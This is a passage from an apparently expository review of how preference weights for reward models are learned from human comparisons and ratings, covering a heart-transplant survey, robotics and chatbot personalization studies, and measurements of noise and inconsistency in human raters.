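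Shen and colleagues suspect that the last-layer rule works because reward is already close to linear in the language models' embeddings. If so, the rule should become less reliable when the embeddings miss something people care about, because it can't distinguish two responses if the network gives both the same features.

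## Studies in which people answered the questions

Researchers can't measure weight error directly in studies with participants, so they check how well the learned weights predict further answers or whether people like the resulting recommendations.

### The heart-transplant survey

Zilberstein and colleagues showed each participant pairs of outcomes described by six measures: life-years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for patients from poorer communities and for biologically disadvantaged patients, and the distance that hearts travel. In one published example, option B raises one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4% but lowers the transplant rate for patients from poorer communities from 62.6% to 57.2%. The other four measures change only slightly. With the participants'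 average weights, scaled to sum to one, B scores about 0.08 higher than A. Someone whose choices were as noisy as the clinician's (β = 10) would still choose A about 30% of the time.

The survey went to members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it, 14 of them with doctorates. They answered an average of 39.8 questions each, with a range of 17 to 74, using the hybrid algorithm with a target weight error of ε = 0.05.

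Another 22 people, or 46% of those who started, quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study. The standard deviation was 11.2 questions, larger than the mean, so most of them probably quit almost immediately and a few stayed much longer. The average of 39.8 therefore covers only the people who finished. It may be too low, because people who needed to answer more questions had more chances to quit.

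### What the 0.05 certificate covers

Weights within 0.05 of the true weights would put about 98% of random pairs of length-1 outcomes in the right order, so a target of 0.05 does not mean a 5% error rate. If its assumptions held and people answered the test questions correctly, the certificate would imply accuracy above 95%.

The method's main assumption is that the answers are correct, apart from the slack of 0.01 in the cutting phase. The stopping rule can't detect larger mistakes, because wrong answers shrink the feasible set too. A participant who pressed "A" and "B" at random would also end up with a small feasible set, probably after a similar number of questions.

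Zilberstein and colleagues point out that people answered about 40 questions on average, which matches their simulations. This shows that the algorithm stops when expected, but only the test answers can reveal whether 40 answers are enough to learn somebody's preferences.

### Ten more questions each

After the algorithm stopped, each participant answered ten random questions. The learned weights correctly predicted 75.8% of these answers. An answer of "too close to call" counted as a prediction error unless the two predicted scores were exactly equal, which almost never happens. Excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers raises the accuracy to 80.0%.

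Zilberstein and colleagues also report accuracy with a tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.1, a prediction counts as correct even if the model scores the wrong option higher, as long as the predicted gap is at most 0.1. Accuracy then rises to 91.2%, or 93.6% without the "too close to call" answers.

That tolerance is generous. If the random outcomes covered the range of length-1 profiles evenly, about half of the pairs had predicted gaps below 0.1 under the published weights. On those pairs, any firm preference counts as correct. The last column below estimates the model's score if participants had chosen by tossing a coin.

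| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" | Coin-toss answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 80.0% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% | 75% |

The model's scores at every tolerance show that it learned something about its participants. But the rise from 80% to 94% comes from looser scoring, and the score expected from coin tosses rises even faster.

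The 75.8% average is also uncertain. Accuracy varied across the 26 participants with a standard deviation of 16.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 82%. Most of that variation could be chance, because scores on ten questions would have a standard deviation of about 13.5 points even if the model's true accuracy were the same for everyone.

The published results lack an important baseline, the accuracy of predicting an individual's answers from the group's average weights. This accuracy might be fairly high, because participants broadly agreed that life-years and survival matter most. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests it is about 68%, without asking that person anything. If so, the 40 personal questions added around 12 percentage points.

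### Explaining the missing accuracy

The choice of test pairs accounts for some of the errors. The figures in the table imply that, with the same people and the same weights, the model was about 87% accurate on pairs with a predicted gap above 0.1 and about 72% accurate on closer pairs.

The test was nevertheless easier than the cutting phase of the survey, because random length-1 outcomes are typically about 0.8 apart, while the options in the cutting phase were at most 0.3 apart. Near ties in the test therefore can't explain why accuracy was so far below 98%, unless people also make mistakes about them.

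Noise could explain the whole difference, because it affects both the survey answers used to learn the weights and the test answers used to check them. Suppose participants follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 25 on the sum-to-one scale, which makes them much more consistent than the clinician. Even perfect weights would then match only about 87% of their test answers. The learned weights would also be imperfect. After 40 near-tied survey questions with options 0.3 apart, the Fisher formula gives a typical weight error of about 0.35 on the unit-length scale, which is seven times the certified figure. Together, the two effects would lower the expected accuracy to about 80%, which is what Zilberstein and colleagues found for firm preferences.

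This calculation is crude because it treats the hybrid as if it were maximum likelihood and ignores the different questions in the sieving phase. But it shows that accuracy can be 80% even when preferences are perfectly linear and participants are fairly careful.

Nonlinear preferences could also produce this figure, which is plausible given how the algorithm chooses questions. In the cutting phase, both options lie close to the outcome that points in the direction of the current estimate, so someone who seems to care mostly about life-years mostly sees outcomes with many life-years. If the value of an extra life-year depends on how many there already are, as in the earlier square-root example, weights learned from these answers may be wrong for the random test questions, which also include outcomes with few life-years.

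The "too close to call" answers may reflect a problem of this kind. The published averages imply that roughly half of the 12 were for pairs with a predicted gap above 0.1, where the model predicted a clear preference but the person reported none. Wrong weights, nonlinear preferences or participants pressing the middle button because they were tired could each explain this, and 12 answers are too few to tell which.

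Zilberstein and colleagues do not report asking any question twice, so we cannot tell how often participants would have contradicted themselves, and therefore how much of the 20% even the best model could have predicted.

Participants could explain their choices in writing, and 13 of them did so at least once. The linear model correctly predicted 82.3% of this group's answers, which implies about 69% for the other 13. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that people who wrote explanations were more engaged and consistent. That is plausible, but simple preferences may also be easier to explain.

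### Predictions from language models

A more flexible predictor should beat the linear model if people's preferences are strongly nonlinear. Zilberstein and colleagues tested this on the 13 participants who had written explanations. They gave a language model each person's survey answers and comments, then asked it to predict the ten test answers.

The study tested three versions with each of three language models. The first version used only the answers and comments. The second also received the learned linear weights and the linear model's prediction. The third used the linear prediction when its gap was above 0.1 and the second version's prediction otherwise. The linear model alone scored 82.3%.

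| Language model | Answers and comments | With linear weights | Close pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

None of the nine combinations beat the linear model. The best was right on 79.2% of the 130 answers, only four fewer than the linear model. If one method was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the answers, a 95% interval for the language model's advantage would run from about −11 to +5 percentage points. A large advantage for the language model is therefore unlikely, and the two methods may well be equally accurate.

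gpt-6-luna did worse than the linear model on close pairs. The third version differs from the linear model only on those pairs, and it got six fewer answers right than the linear model. The second version makes the same predictions as the third on close pairs but got two more answers right overall, so it must have beaten the linear model by two on the clear pairs. Nonlinear preferences should show up on clear pairs, where the linear model is confident but wrong, but a difference of two answers is far too small to show that they did.

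The scoring may have disadvantaged the language models on close pairs. They could predict a tie, which counts as wrong whenever the person expressed a preference, whereas the linear model almost always predicts a preference. The survey questions were also chosen to estimate linear weights, so the language models had little evidence about thresholds or diminishing returns. The experiment supports the linear model as a practical predictor after 40 such questions, but it is weaker evidence that people's preferences are linear.

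### How much accuracy the transplant policy needed

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and used the averages to optimise an allocation policy. The mean weight was 0.37 for life-years, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and 0.04 for the distance hearts travel. In a simulation of transplants from April to December 2019, the current US policy scored 0.308 under these weights and the optimised policy scored 0.441.

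This comparison hardly depends on the weights. The optimised policy does better than the current one on five of the six measures, including life-years per heart (10.1 against 4.5). It does worse only on the average distance hearts travel, which is 731 miles instead of 610. Even ignoring the other four improvements, a person would have to give distance almost three times as much weight as life-years to prefer the current policy.

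A simple policy that always picks the patient with the most life-years to gain scored 0.430, only 0.011 below the optimised policy. The simple policy gains slightly more life-years, and the optimised policy gives more transplants to disadvantaged patients. Despite the small gap in scores, the optimised policy would still rank higher if the weights had large errors. Life-years would need about 14 times the weight of the transplant rate for poorer communities before the simple policy's advantage in life-years outweighed the optimised policy's advantage on that rate alone.

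The study's main policy conclusion would hold even if the weight errors were much larger than 0.05, but errors that large might change a future choice between more evenly balanced policies.

### Evidence against linear rewards in robotics

Older robotics experiments give more direct evidence that a fixed list of features can be inadequate. For *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) recruited 15 licensed drivers to compare simulated car journeys. The initial reward had four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Each driver answered 100 adaptive questions and then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone.

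Katz and colleagues then added a fifth feature, which a small neural network learned from each driver's answers. Test accuracy improved by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose answers the original four features already predicted best.

The improvement may not come entirely from the new feature, because Katz and colleagues also adjusted the four original weights while training the network and compared the result with the unadjusted weights. A fairer baseline would have refitted the four-feature model in the same way. Still, gains as large as 21% suggest that the original features described some drivers badly.

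For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road. The designers' own heading feature had a much flatter curve, so for this driver they seem to have chosen the right quantity but the wrong curve for it.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, give a simpler example in which a robot plays mini-golf with eight targets, and each shot is defined by its speed and angle. A reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest for an extreme shot, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. The distances to the eight targets would work as linear features, but the designer would then have to learn eight weights instead of a nonlinear function of two inputs. Bıyık and colleagues instead modelled the nonlinear function with a Gaussian process, which assumes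 only that similar shots have similar rewards.

Heart-transplant outcomes are a more favourable case for linearity. Nobody wants a middling survival rate, so each measure at least has a fixed direction.

### Rules that people describe

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 participants judge whether an agent picking apples in a small grid world behaved respectfully. Nine others decided what an autonomous car should do when every option would harm somebody. In both studies, most participants described conditional or hierarchical rules when asked how they decided.

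A linear model can represent a hierarchical rule. Suppose a person wants the fewest casualties and considers traffic law only to break ties. If the casualty counts are whole numbers and breaking the law counts as 1, a penalty of 2 per casualty and 1 for breaking the law reproduces the rule exactly. A conditional rule is harder to represent. If picking up litter counts as respectful only in the agent's own orchard, the model needs a feature that combines "litter" and "own orchard", because neither has a fixed value by itself.

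Blair and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 30 labels. The networks correctly predicted 79% of answers about the car, but reached only 59% balanced accuracy on respectful behaviour, where guessing would give 50%. The two tasks differ in their inputs as well as in people's preferences, so the lower figure isn't necessarily due to complicated rules. The study didn't fit a linear reward, so its results don't show how much accuracy one would lose on such rules.

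They also tested GPT-3.5, now an old language model, which discussed a few examples with each participant before predicting their judgements. On respectful behaviour, it reached 68% accuracy after four examples, compared with 59% for the neural networks after 30 labels. On the car dilemmas, it reached 65% after six examples, but the neural networks did better. The transplant result is closer to the car result, in that a language model helps less once a simpler model has enough answers.

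The interviews also showed that several participants changed their idea of respect as they saw more examples, and that some added new criteria when the system suggested alternatives. A model with one fixed set of weights treats the resulting disagreement between early and late answers as noise. Asking more questions would not necessarily reduce this disagreement, because the questions can change what people think.

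### Personal weights from 15 answers

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed fewer answers from each new user because they had already trained the features, a set of base reward functions, on 100 preferences from each of 84 simulated users. A new person's reward is a weighted sum of these functions, so only the weights have to be learned.

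Twenty-eight volunteers then compared two language-model responses for each of 30 prompts. Each person's first 15 answers set their weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to those weights. Participants preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

This figure is a win rate, which differs from predictive accuracy because it depends on how much better the adapted response is as well as on the weights. A system with rough weights could win often if it makes changes the person obviously likes, and one with accurate weights could win only half the time if the language model fails to act on them.

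The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent comparisons. If Shenfeld and colleagues calculated it across participants, the individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, twice what chance alone would produce. Adaptation probably helped some people a lot and others very little.

Adapted responses were preferred more often in a test with simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues ran it on PRISM, a set of preferences from people in many countries, which they extended with synthetic labels. After ten answers, a language-model judge preferred the adapted responses 80.2% of the time. The test with people used different prompts and competing responses, so the difference between 80.2% and 67% doesn't measure the effect of human noise.

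In the same simulations, using more than six base functions brought little improvement with 40 answers per user. More functions can describe a person better, but each adds a weight that the same 40 answers have to determine.

### Do adaptive questions help real people?

The transplant survey had no comparison group that answered random questions, so it can't show how much its adaptive questions helped. An older experiment, *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023), compared adaptive with random questions by asking online workers to choose between policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers recruited 250 people, paid them $2.50 for finishing, and reported results for 193.

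Johnston and colleagues gave each participant a set of adaptive questions and an equally long set of random ones, in either order, with unrelated questions in between. They used a linear utility to recommend a policy from each set of answers. At the end, participants said which of the two recommendations they preferred. The researchers report that the adaptive method outperformed random questions by 21% at recommending policies with a higher utility.

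This design doesn't require knowing anyone's true weights, and comparing the methods within each person removes differences between people. But it provides only one answer per person about the quality of the recommendations, and that answer can be mistaken too. It also measures a choice from a fixed list of policies, so the 21% does not measure the accuracy of the weights or of predictions for other pairs.

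Their adaptive method picks the question that most improves the recommendation's worst-case utility. It also handles mistakes differently from the transplant algorithm. Instead of giving every answer the same small tolerance, it limits the total error over k answers to

Γ(k) = 2σ√k · erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, p is the chosen confidence level and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function. With σ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and ten answers, the total is 0.57. One bad answer can use up the whole allowance without excluding the true weights, provided that the others are correct.

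Random questions were the second-best method in the simulations that preceded this experiment, but they never reached the target in the transplant simulations. The goals differed, and random questions can be good enough to pick a policy from a list even when they are far too slow to determine every weight to within 0.05.

Market researchers tested adaptive questions on people much earlier than the recent studies of AI systems did, and on a larger scale. Johnston and colleagues list studies with 330 people choosing laptop bags, 354 helping to design an executive education programme, and 2,255 wine consumers.

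| Study | People | Answers used per person | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zilberstein and colleagues, transplants | 26 | 39.8 on average | 75.8% of test answers predicted |
| Katz and colleagues, driving | 15 | 100 | 2–21% gain in accuracy from a learned feature, for 14 people |
| Blair and colleagues, respectful agents | 21 | 30 | 59% balanced accuracy (neural network) |
| Blair and colleagues, car dilemmas | 9 | 30 | 79% accuracy (neural network) |
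| Shenfeld and colleagues, chatbot responses | 28 | 15 | 67% win rate over GPT-4o |
| Johnston and colleagues, COVID-19 policies | 193 | equal adaptive and random sets | 21% better recommendations than random questions |

The results in the last column measure different things, so the table can't show how accuracy grows with the number of answers. For that, a study would have to test the same people on the same held-out questions after, say, 10, 20 and 40 answers.

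Adaptive questions may also fail to help when the model is wrong. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that their usefulness for learning moral preferences depends on what is assumed about those preferences and how much people's answers vary. Both matter in the transplant survey, where the algorithm uses its current estimate to choose which outcomes a person sees. Mixing some random questions into an adaptive survey would make it slightly longer, but would help designers notice when the linear model fails, because random questions still cover parts of the range that the adaptive method has stopped asking about.

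## Measurements of noise in human ratings

The published results of the transplant survey do not show how often people contradict themselves. Other researchers have measured this by repeating questions, sometimes days apart.

### Twenty answers to one question

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

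Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers that match their more frequent choice. Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% on three pairs with an obvious answer and 85.8% to 87.9% on three controversial pairs.

The true instability is probably somewhat higher than measured. Someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would still look 59% stable on average, because one side nearly always comes up more often. The figures also cover only the 52 people, out of 82 recruits, who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions. Those who dropped out may have been less careful.

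### Turning agreement into a flip rate

Most studies repeat a question only once. Suppose each answer departs from the person's real preference with probability η, independently of the other answer. Two answers agree if both are right, which has probability (1 − η)², or both are wrong, which has probability η². The chance of agreement is therefore

1 − 2η(1 − η).

If 82% of repeated answers agree, η is 0.1. At 68% agreement it is 0.2, and at 58% it is 0.3. The kidney figures don't need this conversion, because stability already compares each answer with the person's usual choice.

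*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants compare two chatbot responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one response drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The formula gives η = 0.2.

That estimate is very rough, since sampling error alone allows any η from 0.12 to 0.31. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", and choosing it the second time counted as disagreement. In the main study, people chose it 18% of the time. If they chose it equally often in the repeat session, 83% of the remaining answers agreed, and η was only about 0.09.

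A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which a person agrees with their own earlier answers. At η = 0.2, a model with perfect weights would match 80% of the person's answers, while their earlier answers would match only 68%.

### When repeated answers are not independent

Memory makes people look more reliable than they are. If the true flip rate η is 0.1 but people remember and repeat half of their earlier answers, agreement rises from 82% to 91%, and the formula gives an estimated η of about 0.05.

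A consistent bias can hide errors completely. Someone who always picks the left-hand option when unsure will repeat the same answer if the layout never changes, but will contradict herself whenever the options swap sides. Shuffling the positions, as in the kidney study, makes this bias show up as noise. A genuine change of mind raises the estimated error rate because the formula counts it as an error, whereas memory lowers the estimate.

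Pooling people with different flip rates also lowers the estimate of η. On one controversial kidney pair, people departed from their usual choice 13.6% of the time on average, but some never did and others split their answers almost evenly. The average and spread imply that two answers from the same person would agree about 80% of the time, which the formula converts to an η between 11% and 12%.

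Independence matters most for methods that ask the same question many times. *A Probabilistic Approach for Alignment with Human Comparisons* (Cao and Bayati, 2024) repeats each comparison until one answer is far enough ahead. If a 2.5% chance of error is acceptable, it can stop after 11 identical answers in a row. This assumes the 11 judgements are independent. If a person with a 10% flip rate remembers their first answer and repeats it ten times, the conclusion is wrong 10% of the time.

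### Disagreement between people

Two people can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. In one of the controversial kidney pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The first patient received 53% of the choices, so two answers from different people agreed about half the time, as often as random choices would. But two answers from the same person agreed about 80% of the time.

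Together, these figures show how much of the disagreement comes from values. Let a be the agreement rate within a person and q the chance that two people have the same real preference. If everyone has the same flip rate, two people agree with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and 50% agreement between people, q is 0.5, which means about half of all pairs of participants really preferred different patients. A designer who treated all the disagreement as noise would estimate η = 0.5 and conclude that the answers contained no information.

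Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. With logistic regression, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 82.7% of all possible patient pairs, and models of different people agreed on 77.7%. They were surprised that the difference was so small. It understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each single-session model was fitted to at most 60 answers, whereas the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Even when the answers came from a fixed rule with no errors, models from different sessions agreed on only 89.3% of pairs.

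The paper concludes from the gap between 82.7% and 89.3% that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Some people may, but random mistakes would also make the fitted models differ, even if nobody's weights changed.

Averages over many people can be very stable even when individuals are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured preferences between chatbot responses with different advertising placements. Random halves of the answers gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of 0.966 to 0.975. Individual ratings can be very noisy and still produce such a figure. For example, if single ratings of an item correlate at only 0.1, the averages of two groups of 290 ratings correlate at 0.97.

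Selecting raters by how often they agree with someone else also mixes up differences in values with errors. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI hired people to compare responses for InstructGPT, an early chatbot, it generally rejected applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Suppose one applicant makes mistakes on only 5% of questions but has different preferences from the researchers on a quarter of them. She agrees with them 72.5% of the time, so she is rejected. Another applicant, who shares all their preferences but makes mistakes on 20% of questions, agrees 80% of the time and passes. The rule makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the researchers' preferences, which OpenAI said it was, but it doesn't select the most consistent raters.

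### Do errors cluster at near ties?

The kidney results are hard to reconcile with a constant flip rate, because people were more than ten times as likely to depart from their usual choice on controversial pairs as on easy ones. But a group can be divided over a pair without any one person finding it a near tie. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 participants never changed their answer.

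A better test compares the score gap with stability for each person. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each participant's answers and calculated the gap for each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, larger gaps went with more stable answers (rank correlation 0.54). This result is partly circular, because the fits included the repeated answers. If someone chooses each patient in a pair equally often, the fit tends to give both patients nearly equal scores. Fitting the weights only to the other questions would have avoided this problem.

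Response times and confirmations provide separate evidence, which fits hesitation over a difficult decision better than haste or slips of the finger. On the pair described above, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. The medians were 8 and 6 seconds, and the other two controversial pairs showed the same pattern. If haste had caused most of the reversals, they should have been faster. Slips of the finger are also unlikely, because people had to confirm each choice in a window and went back less than 2% of the time.

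In the chatbot study, people repeated 73.9% of the preferences they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The higher rate for stronger preferences again fits Bradley-Terry, but with only 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points. The result fits the bounded-error model less well, because people failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" preferences. That should not happen if they make mistakes only when the difference in quality between two responses is below some small tolerance.

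The researchers therefore trained and tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs. This gives cleaner labels, but it may discard some of the most informative comparisons, those between very different responses that nearly tie. The model's accuracy of 72.8% also applies only to the clearer pairs.

Some apparent mistakes reflect indifference. The kidney study had no tie button, so a participant who valued two patients equally had to pick one, and her choices could look unstable even though her mind hadn't changed. A tie button lets people avoid such guesses, but the transplant participants may also have used theirs when the options were not nearly tied.

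### Ratings against comparisons

If people compared two items by first scoring each one, scores would always contain at least as much information as comparisons, because anyone could sort the scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned 100 people per task to give either scores or comparisons. They then converted each person's scores into comparisons between consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error.

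| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
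| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for those tasks the figures measure how often people disagreed with each other, which may partly reflect taste.

Differences in how people use the rating scale can't fully explain the result. Shah and colleagues sorted each person's numbers separately, which removes any constant tendency to rate high or low. Their findings suggest that people judge pairs differently from single items, as the later paper *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also argues.

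The time savings are less certain. The times are medians for a whole task, and the comparison version presented the items in pairs, so it probably required fewer answers. The table therefore doesn't show that one comparison is faster than one rating.

Each comparison also contains less detail than a number, so fewer errors may not lead to better estimates. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For spelling mistakes, ratings had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358. For piano notes, comparisons had the lower error, 0.444 against 0.508, but results varied so much between draws that the difference is not convincing. Before measuring the error, the researchers rescaled both sets of estimates to the correct range, which supplied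 the scale that comparisons cannot reveal.

Shah and colleagues also prove that, under Gaussian noise, the better format depends on how noisy each one is, not on the number of answers. But their bounds are too far apart to determine the noise level at which the better format changes. If the standard deviation of the comparison noise equals the largest possible item score, the upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of more than 500 million. They recommend measuring both kinds of noise on a few questions with known answers. Preferences have no known correct answers, so a designer would have to repeat questions instead.

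Rounding scores to the nearest 0.1 typically adds an error of only 0.03, which is small compared with most rating noise. But if the clinician rounds this way, C and D both become 0.5 and her preference for D disappears. Asking her again would not remove the error, because she would round the same way.

Occasional large errors do more damage. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings on a 100-point scale in two existing data sets. In PRISM, one person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, another person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

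Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the prompts are similar and the scores differ by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of rating pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is not an error rate, because in four of the seven prompt pairs the prompts differed in meaning and one deserved a higher score. For the three prompt pairs with equivalent meaning, 29% of rating pairs differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30.

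If the errors were independent and Gaussian, the 29% would imply a standard deviation of about 10 points per rating, and only 3.5% of the differences would exceed 30 points. The actual share was nearly five times as high. Most people rated the equivalent prompts similarly, but a minority rated them very differently. Least squares is a poor fit for such data because it gives large errors the most influence.

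The format may also change which preference people express. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding of preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B a higher number. Weights learned from ratings can then differ from weights learned from comparisons, no matter how many answers people give.

Cao and Bayati first fit a model to many noisy numerical labels to find the few features that matter, then ask people for comparisons to refine the weights of those features. In their theory, this takes less data than labels alone when the labels are noisy and the comparisons are accurate. The advantage shrinks if people become less accurate as the options get closer, because the later comparisons are between the closest options.

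Language models used as raters show a similar difference between formats. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models judge how strongly texts supported or opposed human values. When the models gave scores directly, they disagreed 48% of the time about whether a text supported or opposed a value, compared with 29% when the researchers derived the scores from rankings. The ranking method combines many judgements of each text, so averaging may account for much of the improvement.

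### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Some apparent noise arises because people compare options differently from how the algorithm assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) studied this with a delivery game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Most algorithms assume that people compare two short paths by their total points. This total is a linear reward whose features are the numbers of moves, coins and arrivals. Under the alternative "regret" model, people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available.

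Suppose one three-move path collects a coin but leads away from the destination, for a total of −2, while the other heads straight for the destination, for a total of −3. People choose the first if they add up points and the second if they judge the decisions. If they consistently chose the second, a linear model would give coins a negative weight, and asking more questions of this kind would not correct that weight.

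Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of making people's answers fit a chosen model better. Showing people each path's total points, or its regret, significantly improved the corresponding model's fit in groups of about 40 people. Training people to calculate these quantities also worked, with ten people per group. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards the sum of points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on the regret model's fit. The significance tests for the smaller groups treat each answer as a separate observation, so they probably overstate how well ten people represent everyone else.

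A better fit sometimes produced a worse reward. After people learned to add up points, algorithms that used their answers found a near-optimal driving strategy less often than algorithms that used untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to the sum model, which sometimes can't identify the reward from the comparisons.

Training can also tire people. When participants learned the regret method in one game and then applied it in another, their answers fitted the regret model no better than a control group's. They also reported more trouble concentrating than people who had learned to add up points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains the lack of improvement, but the control group's answers already fitted the regret model quite well, which left little room to improve.

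Such training may change people's preferences instead of revealing them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their training changes only how people express a fixed reward. That is plausible in their game, because the instructions told everyone what each event was worth. But a clinician has no such instructions, and if a survey asks her which transplant programme has better immediate outcomes, she may give less weight to long-term survival. Her answers could become more consistent while the learned weights moved further from what she wants. Ghafouri and colleagues strengthen this objection by citing decades of research in which people construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Researchers could test for this by building one policy from trained answers and another from untrained answers, then asking people which they prefer.

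### Reliable and unreliable raters

People differ widely in consistency. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the kidney study gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs, while a few split their answers almost evenly on a controversial pair. It is hard to predict who will be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation between raters in PluriHarms.

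Removing inconsistent raters can change the preferences that a data set represents. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. The scale may cause part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. A filter based on score differences would then remove people with moderate views as well as careless ones.

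A learner can instead keep every rater and model how reliable each one is. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues choose the rater whose answer should improve the estimate most. Like Liu and colleagues, they find that this is often not the most consistent rater. Their method assumes that every rater's sensitivity β is known in advance.

Repeating a question gives only partial information about β. Suppose one rater gives her usual answer to a question 90% of the time and another gives his 80% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, their log-odds are 2.2 and 1.4. If they have the same weights, her β is about 1.6 times his. But she may care more about the features on which the two options differ. The difference in reward would then be larger for her, and the same β could fit both raters. To tell these explanations apart, the learner also needs her answers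 to questions with other trade-offs.
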